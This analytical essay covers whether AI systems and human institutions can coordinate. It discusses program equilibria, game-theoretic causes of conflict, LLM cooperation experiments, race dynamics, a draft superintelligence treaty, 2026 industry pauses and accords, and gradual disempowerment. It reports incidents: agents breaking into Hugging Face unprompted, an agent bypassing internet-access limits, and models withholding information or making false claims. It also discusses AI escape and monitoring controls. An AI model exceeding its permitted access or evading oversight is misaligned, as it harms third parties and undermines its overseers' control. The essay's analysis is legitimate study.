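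AI systems might also cooperate without merging, by reading each other's code. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both copies cooperate, and neither owner can gain by substituting a different program, because the other program would detect the difference and defect. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. Other researchers have since designed more flexible programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will too.

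People can't show one another their intentions in this way, so they need courts and threats. An example from a LessWrong discussion shows what happens without them. Two countries, A and B, know that A would win a war nine times in ten, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting B keep its independence only if it comes up ten. But if A loses the roll, it can go to war anyway. That would reduce B's chance of staying independent from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, so B has no reason to accept. The deal fails even though both sides know everything relevant. Two AI systems that merged would avoid this problem, because neither would be left to start a war.

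Sceptics doubt that an AI could prove its intentions to another, because it might choose which code to show, and nobody knows whether the ability to detect lies improves faster than the ability to tell them. Today's language models could show each other billions of numbers, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from them. Merging as Dai describes it also requires the two systems to build a third that pursues exactly the goal they agreed on, so they would have to solve the alignment problem themselves.

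Dai argues more generally that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that competition will favour minds that coordinate well. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to get better at making agreements, but it doesn't show when they will become better at it than people, or that they will ever be perfect at it.

### Why perfect reasoners might still fight

Researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems start from the fact that war is wasteful, so two rational systems should usually prefer some deal to fighting. If they fight anyway, either no deal would satisfy both or they cannot reach one that would. Better reasoning does not necessarily remove either obstacle.

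One cause is private information. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning against a weak B and a 40 per cent chance against a strong B. After the cost of war, a weak B expects 10 from fighting, so it would surrender up to 90 of the resources to avoid it. A strong B expects 50, so it would surrender no more than 50.

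If A demands 50, it gets 50 whether B is weak or strong. If it demands 90, it gets 90 from a weak B and can expect 30 from fighting a strong one, for an average of 60. A therefore demands 90, which leads to war half the time even though neither side has made a mistake.

A strong B could try to prevent the war by revealing its weapons. But if A could then prepare for them and raise its own chance of winning to 65 per cent, B would expect only 25 from fighting, and A would demand 75. B does better by keeping its weapons secret and fighting, from which it expects 50. A trusted inspector that confirmed B's strength and revealed nothing else would let them settle.

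The ability to make binding promises can also cause fights. Suppose each side can irrevocably commit to refusing less than 70. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other settles for 30. If both commit, they fight and expect 10 each. When both sides reason alike, each commits half the time in equilibrium, so they fight a quarter of the time.

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a problem he called a commitment race. Each side wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, so faster thinking doesn't solve the problem. The two sides could agree in advance to make only commitments that leave room for compromise. But stopping to put such safeguards in place may be dangerous during a fast race to build AI.

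Two systems may also have different ideas of fairness. One might insist on equal shares and the other on shares based on contribution, even though both would rather accept either division than fight. Or they may want to harm each other. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, no outcome can please both, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Honest disclosure and binding promises don't remove these two causes of conflict.

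This applies even to AI systems that try to do what their owners want, since they might make an irrevocable threat that their owners would never have approved. But the examples show only that conflict is possible, not how often very capable systems would fail to avoid it, and the commenter under Casper's post claimed only that being smarter solves most coordination problems.

### Loyal machines in a bad system

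Andrew Critch, who objected to plans for a "pivotal act", has also argued that a disaster could happen without any particular AI being to blame. In 2021 he coined the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that continue even if the people or machines taking part are replaced. Pollution on the lake is an example, because if Steve retired, another farmer would switch off his filter for the same reason. In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management to keep up with their rivals, until the automated companies mostly serve one another and people can no longer control them.

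Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the shareholders in the story eventually receive no profit from the companies they supposedly own, so the companies' AI systems are not doing what their owners want. He thought that solving "single-single alignment" (getting one AI to do what one person wants) would basically prevent such disasters. He also expected reasonably well-aligned AI systems to coordinate much as people do.

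Critch agreed with more of this than Christiano had expected, writing that "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem". But he thinks companies will start using an AI once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors. Humans may need AI to be much more reliable than that to survive in an economy full of it. If so, the race prevents the owners from getting the loyal AI that would let them escape it.

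If each fish farmer had a superintelligent and perfectly loyal adviser, it would tell him that he would gain much more from an enforceable pact than from switching off his filter. A thousand such advisers could probably write one in an afternoon. Christiano's view seems right for the lake, where the farmers have time to negotiate and a court to enforce the result. Critch's worry is more serious in situations where anyone who stops to negotiate falls behind.

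Christiano and Critch agreed that greater intelligence and better cooperation both help people deal with problems but also bring future problems sooner. Christiano guessed that improving cooperation has a better ratio of benefit to harm than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate. Critch added that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, since people who expect others to cheat may cheat first.

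### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Experiments give some support to the idea that cleverer people cooperate more, at least when they meet repeatedly. The economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at different universities between 1959 and 2003. He reported in 2008 that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average score in the SAT, an entrance exam. However, universities with high scores also differ in other ways, including how rich their students are.

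Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested the idea more directly in a 2019 paper. They split people by intelligence test score into higher and lower groups that were otherwise very similar, and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the long run, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong when players had to weigh an immediate gain from cheating against larger losses later.

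Greater intelligence could help people cooperate without making them kinder. Fish farmers who expect to stay in business have a selfish reason to keep a pact if cheating would end it, and a cleverer farmer is more likely to see this and remember it when tempted to cheat. A farmer who will face the choice only once has no such reason.

In one-off games, careful thought may reduce cooperation. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Players in such a game can pay into a common fund, which grows and is then divided equally among all of them, including those who paid nothing. Rand's team concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, though other researchers dispute this interpretation.

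### Do reasoning models free ride?

In 2024, the most capable language models were the best at sharing a resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it as five copies of the same model sharing a resource in three scenarios. In one, they fish from a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tons, so they can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 tons each, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, which is too little for each to take 12 in the third month.

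All but the most powerful models used up the fish or other shared resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The researchers thought the models might not be foreseeing the results of their actions, so they tried telling them how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink. Greater intelligence is an obvious remedy for coordination failures caused by ignorance.

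Models that reason at length before answering gave a different result. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared such models with ordinary ones from the same four companies. In their public goods game, four players each chose whether to pay into a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally, so a player got back 50 cents of each dollar contributed. This is how often the models cooperated in 100 one-off trials of each game:

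| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

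Cooperation rates vary almost as much between companies as between reasoning and ordinary models. Claude cooperated nearly every time even when it reasoned, while DeepSeek's ordinary model hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning, but Li and Shirado got a similar result from GPT-4o alone. When they made it reason through the public goods game in fifteen steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

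A player who cares only about its own earnings should refuse to pay in a one-off game, so the reasoning models may have solved the problem correctly. Their behaviour reduced earnings more when groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of it, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. This is a small multipolar trap, since a selfish player earns more than the others in its group, but groups with more selfish players earn less. However, the players had been told only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason to plan ahead than the people in Proto's experiment.

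Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to its fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the group shared it equally. In one of the groups, players could also spend tokens to reward or fine each other. A fine cost one token and took three from its target. Each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

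| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Players giving 5 or less | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The first two are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, about as much as Llama. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. As o3-mini's effort increased, it contributed more and earned less. At high effort, it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed anything. It also had the highest ratio of fines to rewards of any model,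 so although the players could use fines to enforce an agreement, they probably wasted many of their tokens on punishment.

### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced all of those models. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. It then tested four remedies: repeating the game, showing players one another's reputations, letting them delegate their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts to pay each other depending on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Repeating the game was much less effective when partners kept changing. The remedies worked better when the experiment favoured the strategies that earned the most, so selection for success can support cooperation if the rules are good.

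Newer models also respond strongly to how their partners behave. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones. Cooperation rose from about 42 to 62 per cent when a partner had a good reputation, but partners' displays of emotion made no overall difference.

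Models from different companies still differ in how often they cooperate. In the cooperation games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57 per cent. The previous version of Claude Opus, 4.5, cooperated 70 per cent of the time, too small a difference from 4.6 to show a trend.

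These results fit the human experiments fairly well, and they don't support a simple rule that smarter models are more selfish. A clever player cheats a stranger it will never meet again and cooperates when cheating would hurt it later. If that pattern holds, greater intelligence makes good institutions more useful but doesn't replace them. The AI agents that failed at barter likewise did well once people built them an exchange.

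However, self-interest can't explain every failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told eight models to maximise the whole group's revenue in a task where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The researchers then automated one side of the communication to find out whether the models were unable or unwilling to help. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it.

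A model that can solve the problem may therefore still fail to cooperate because of behavior it learned in training. Developers can change that behavior for better or worse. *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, found that models trained to win over an audience usually made more false claims. None of these games closely resembles a contest between superintelligent systems that could rewrite themselves or prove their intentions.

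### Cooperation for whose benefit

AI systems that cooperate perfectly with each other may not benefit people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together in July to break into the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

The essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that AI systems can get nearly all the benefits of working together without solving alignment. Some people hope that they will have to solve it, because each needs to know which of the others it can trust. But an AI that gives tasks to copies of itself can supervise them, since they are no smarter than it is. AI systems with different designs can rely on deposits, track records, and proof of what code each is running. Human strangers cooperate with the help of courts and reputations, although nobody has a good theory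 of human values. An AI would face the full alignment problem only if it built a successor smarter than itself, and an obedient AI might do that without caring what the successor wanted.

Hanson has suggested how people could benefit from cooperation among machines that don't share human values. He compares humans in a world run by robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans, people could live comfortably on their savings. He would therefore try to preserve today's laws into the age of AI.

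Dai answers this in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AI systems can keep the peace by merging, they won't need laws and will have no reason of their own to maintain the ones that protect people. On this view, humanity's position weakens as machines get better at coordinating with each other. The argument depends on merging being easy and common. If millions of AI systems kept trading through contracts and courts, as Krier imagines, some of the protection Hanson describes might survive.

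The same post describes a trap for AI developers. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that humans can correct it or shut it down. But an AI that its owner can shut down can't easily merge with one that has no off switch or answers to somebody else. If merging gives AI systems a large advantage, developers who keep control will lose to those who give it up. Smarter AI might eventually find a way out, but developers would have to decide whether to keep the off switch before they had such AI to advise them.

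## Whether institutions can restrain competition over AI

Smarter AI may one day help people make and keep agreements, but people have to use the institutions they have now to restrain the race to build it. Restraining that race is the hardest test for anyone who prefers institutions to a superintelligent ruler. Alexander says an agreement needs most of the world's force on its side, and the winner of the race might end up with that force.

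### The race as a trap

Two developers, A and B, can each race to build a superintelligence or slow down until they know how to make it safe. Suppose these numbers measure how good each result is for them:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| A races | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If both race, neither takes much care, so each gets only 4. Both would prefer a joint slowdown, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one on the lake.

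Some developers may fear a rushed superintelligence so much that they wouldn't want to race alone. Suppose winning that way is worth 8 to them instead of 12. Slowing down is now best if the other developer slows down too, and racing is best if the other races. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, a developer can expect 10*p* from slowing down and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Two developers who would rather slow down together will therefore keep racing if each thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of slowing down.

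*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who worry about a catastrophe as "stuck in a collective action problem". The authors note that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would go on without him.

Developers fear slowing down alone because of what whoever wins the race might do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build a superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm every other power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but plausible. Anyone who believes it will want a much stronger assurance than a rival's promise before slowing down.

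A pause by one country wouldn't gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to the average gap Epoch AI has measured. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they expect someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat on a joint slowdown. In the table, racing alone is worth 12. If inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a secret racer early enough for the other developer to start racing too, cheating an honest partner is worth 12(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, or 12 − 8*q*. This is less than the 10 from a joint slowdown once *q* exceeds 25 per cent.

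Each developer still needs some trust in the other, because slowing down while the other cheats is worth only 4*q*. Inspectors can reduce the trust needed even if they miss some cheating. If they catch half of all cheating in time, a developer should slow down when the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If they catch nine-tenths, the chance that the rival slows down need only be just over 7 per cent.

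### A treaty to stop the race

Yudkowsky once hoped for a single well-designed AI, but he and Soares now want an international ban on building superintelligence. The website of their 2025 book includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its drafters offer as an illustration rather than a finished text. They say they aren't experts in international law and that most of their numbers are guesses.

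The draft relies on the fact that training a powerful AI takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. It would ban using more than 10^24 calculations to train a model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs of 10^22 to 10^24 calculations in advance and hand over their code, and a new agency could monitor or stop these runs. Smaller runs would need no permission.

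These limits are low. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train its model R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for a model that anyone can download. Both runs used several times as many calculations as the ban would allow.

Governments would also have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The drafters rate one H100 at 990 trillion calculations a second. At that rate, a cheat with a hidden cluster just under the limit would need at least two years to do the 10^24 calculations of a banned run, even with the chips running nonstop at full speed. The same chips could do 10^22 calculations in about a week.

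Inspectors could watch the chips in person or through tamper-proof cameras, measure how much power the chips used, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether it matched. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The agency would also track new chips from factory to destination, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, this would give other countries a reason to join.

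A cap on calculations is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same number. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what once took 27 times as many. The draft would therefore ban or control research into better training methods and better AI chips. To enforce this, the agency could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The research controls are the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to check, since a researcher can think of an improvement without using a large data centre.

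A council of 15 countries would supervise the agency, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft gives no country a veto over these votes. If the council found a violation, it could demand that the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member countries could sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or bomb them, even in a country that had never signed.

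The agency would inspect, and national governments would supply the force. This avoids creating a new ruler with an army, but the treaty then depends on its members' willingness to act. Threatening a small country's data centre might work, but bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Neither country is therefore likely to stay in the treaty unless it wants to.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, accept this. In their version, the United States and China would govern the agreement at first and admit other countries later. Each could use its own intelligence services to check the other. They think such an agreement would have worked technically in late 2025, but better algorithms or more widely available chips could make it unworkable. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They also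 list drawbacks, including the loss of some useful AI, the end of America's lead and some added risk of authoritarian government, though they consider that risk smaller than on the present course.

One reader of the book thought that a treaty couldn't possibly achieve what its supporters wanted, and that this would take something like a world government, which would be almost impossible to create. Supporters of a ban can reply that a coalition needs to control only advanced chips. A few companies make most of these chips, just as a few companies made most CFCs. But a country that gives up superintelligence may fear losing its independence, which no country risked by signing the Montreal Protocol.

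### Letting rivals buy shares

Bostrom, who gave this debate the idea of a singleton, has proposed something less drastic. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), he suggests letting companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. The companies would invite people and governments worldwide to buy shares, including governments that might otherwise be rivals. A company's host country could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign investors.

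One version has a single leading company. Any one foreign country might own up to 20 per cent of it, and some shares would carry a thousand votes each. Governments could help this company get far ahead by subsidising it and hindering its competitors. In another, several companies compete. Bostrom doesn't choose between them, though he points out that if one of several companies held back a harmful product, another might sell it.

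The table shows how shared ownership might weaken the race. Suppose A and B each own 20 per cent of the other. If A races alone, it keeps 9.6 of its 12 and B gets the other 2.4, so A would now prefer the 10 from a joint slowdown. Cross-ownership therefore removes the reason to cheat a partner who is sure to cooperate. The danger remains, however, because each side would still race unless it thought the other was more than 80 per cent likely to slow down.

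However, shareholders can divide profits much more easily than power. If half of the 12 is military advantage that A can't share, A gets 6 plus 80 per cent of the other 6, or 10.8, and is again tempted to race. Bostrom acknowledges that China might run its own projects even if it owned a large stake in American companies and trusted the United States to respect it, because the United States might still refuse to export its best AI. He claims only that the investment might "at the margins" make rivals hurry less.

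Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a project run by the American government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If every American had an equal stake in a government project and nobody else had any, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at 0.90 to 0.92. On this measure open investment is slightly less unequal, but he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

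The proposal's great advantage over the treaty is that it requires so little change. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" in an introduction to a later version, since anyone can already buy shares in several of the companies that build AI or supply the chips. But this also weakens the case for it as a way to slow the race, because people in many countries owned such shares in 2026 and the companies still raced.

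### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The developers in the model behave the same way when they don't trust each other. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the original promise, so the company was free to rewrite it when the competition got harder.

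Developers did stop some work later that year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, but began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted more work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, and it reportedly shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

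These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always prevents developers from stopping. Two weeks is a substantial delay in a field where the median lead on Epoch's index has lasted about seven weeks. But the companies stopped because they had lost control of their own systems, and they also had a commercial interest in stopping systems that attack strangers. Each company decided for itself when to start again. The pauses don't show that a developer would hold back a system that worked well and obeyed instructions because safety required it.

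In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a broader slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the proposal on evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Musk endorsed the essay in a short post. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

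So the companies promised the part of the plan that each could carry out without slowing down. The promise may still be useful. Independent evaluators who could tell rivals what they saw would make a secret race easier to detect, so a later agreement would require less trust. But if they reported only to the company that let them in, they might make its systems safer without reassuring anyone else.

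Companies would also face a legal difficulty in slowing down together, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has warned that companies might use fears about safety to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, and because of it a joint slowdown would probably need a government's approval.

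### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a one-page agreement on safety. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models during training and use, in particular to prevent them from breaking into other computer systems.
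2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any problems.
3. Outside auditors will assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of each company's board will review the audits and make sure that somebody acts on them.

The agreement has no formal enforcement mechanism, to use Alexander's term. Trump called it "morally binding", and the only people who can punish a company for breaking it are that company's own directors. Some commentators also questioned whether the controls were strict or clear enough, and the agreement doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

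The accord has at least led to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to have held their first board reviews. Until those dates pass, nobody can say whether the accord has changed how the companies behave. It could make accidents like the one at Hugging Face less likely, but none of its four layers limits how quickly anyone may build a more capable system.

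The American government has other powers it could use. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June, for officials to examine powerful models before their release. In October he set up a group of senior officials to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. The FTC's investigation of several AI companies has more force, since Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Under existing law, the FTC can punish companies for deceiving or harming consumers, but that wouldn't stop a race between companies that had told the truth. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

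### Talks with China

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese statement calls them an "AI Dialogue".

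The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected talks between the two countries to lead them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to warn each other about serious incidents. Bessent, who spoke shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen in November, also said the countries would go on competing. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep America's lead.

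Neither country agreed to train fewer or smaller models, and neither can penalise the other for failing to report an incident. The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick message might persuade China that the attack was an accident. And if the two countries get used to comparing tests, each may come to trust the other more to keep a stronger agreement. But these talks are very far from the treaty that Scher and colleagues want.

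### Binding law in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the accord by making some duties compulsory. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

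This gives careful companies some protection against careless ones, since all of them must follow the same rules to sell in Europe. The King of the Lake protects a farmer who wants to run his filter in the same way. But the EU's threshold is ten times as high as the one in the draft treaty, and exceeding it brings more duties rather than a ban. The Act also concentrates on models that companies put on the market, so a developer might escape much of it by using its best system only for its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

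In July 2026 the EU also postponed a separate set of duties, covering high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. A law with penalties is much harder to abandon than a company's promise, but legislators can still delay it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Treaties and laws are supposed to stop someone from building a dangerous AI or using it to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if nobody seized power and every AI did what its owner wanted. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, and AI could end that dependence.

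Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is unintended. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to keep many people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way is more important than it looks, because people have never had to live without it.

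In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect both shares to fall if machines do most of the work. Like Alexander, they think businesses would then have less reason to serve ordinary people. They apply the same reasoning to governments and culture.

A ruler who cares only about tax revenue and takes 30 per cent of everything the country produces will build schools if they bring in more revenue than they cost. If a dollar spent on schools eventually raises workers' output by $5, the ruler gets back $1.50. If machines do most of the work and the same dollar raises output by only $1, the ruler gets back 30 cents, and only a government that cared about its people or had to answer to them would still pay for the schools.

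Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live mainly on oil. Governments there depend less on taxes from their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, undemocratic governments invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and both countries later became democracies. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may survive the loss of the conditions that produced them, at least for a while.

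Soldiers and police officers restrain a government too, since they can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces wouldn't face such refusals, and better surveillance might let it stop a protest before anyone arrived. Officials also use their judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the laws, citizens might find the laws too complicated to challenge without another AI.

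All of this could happen without anyone planning it. As in Critch's story, companies would automate to keep up with their rivals, and countries would automate their armies and government offices for the same reason. Changes in one area would also weaken resistance in the others. A company that had replaced its workers could spend its profits on lobbying against laws meant to protect workers, and on media that made those laws unpopular. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could simply use the state to protect their place in the economy.

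In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what happens. Total output might still grow quickly, which would make the change harder to notice. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford to live. They suggest some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

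If they are right, solving the race between developers wouldn't be enough. The six companies could pass every audit under the White House accord, and their customers could still use obedient AI to replace workers, soldiers and officials.

### Whether people would notice and resist

The reply readers discussed most is that aligned AI would itself solve the problem. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, people could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it. They would still own property and vote, and they could sue a company that drifted from its purpose. On this view, humanity would lose control gradually only if the advisers were secretly disloyal or a few people had seized power, which are both more familiar dangers.

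A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that even giving every person a perfectly loyal representative might not prevent the outcome. With climate change, for example, scientists have explained the danger clearly for decades, but governments have still done too little. An adviser can tell a company's director that automation will eventually leave people powerless, but if the director alone holds back, a less cautious company takes her customers. She is in the same position as Steve's neighbours on the lake, who also understood what was happening.

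However, the advisers could go beyond warnings and help millions of people find allies, draft a law and see who was breaking it, as Krier hopes his delegates will. One reader described the outcome as a contest between people's growing ability to coordinate and their growing ability to cheat. The reader thought coordination would probably win if everyone's AI improved at about the same speed, but expected much less from coordination if some people's AI improved faster.

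An AI adviser that companies or officials can restrict may be least useful to the people who need it most. Another reader imagined asking a well-behaved AI for help and being told that the government needed major reform, but that the AI couldn't advise on anything that might destabilise the government because that would be illegal.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises different objections. It guesses that outcomes of this kind are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also denies that handing decisions to AI is always a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their lives. This is true of people who can take the decisions back, but the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins when they can't, because institutions no longer need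 anything from them.

The same post suggests that people could deal with the problems as they arise. For instance, governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, or citizens could own shares in the whole economy. Either would give people money after their wages disappeared. But a government that no longer depended on its citizens could cut the payments or change the rules on ownership, so these remedies depend on strong political rights.

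*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a good criticism, because mass unemployment might cause unrest, damage the markets that pay for AI or lead voters to demand limits, and any of these could slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that countries have a strong reason to keep going if their rivals do.

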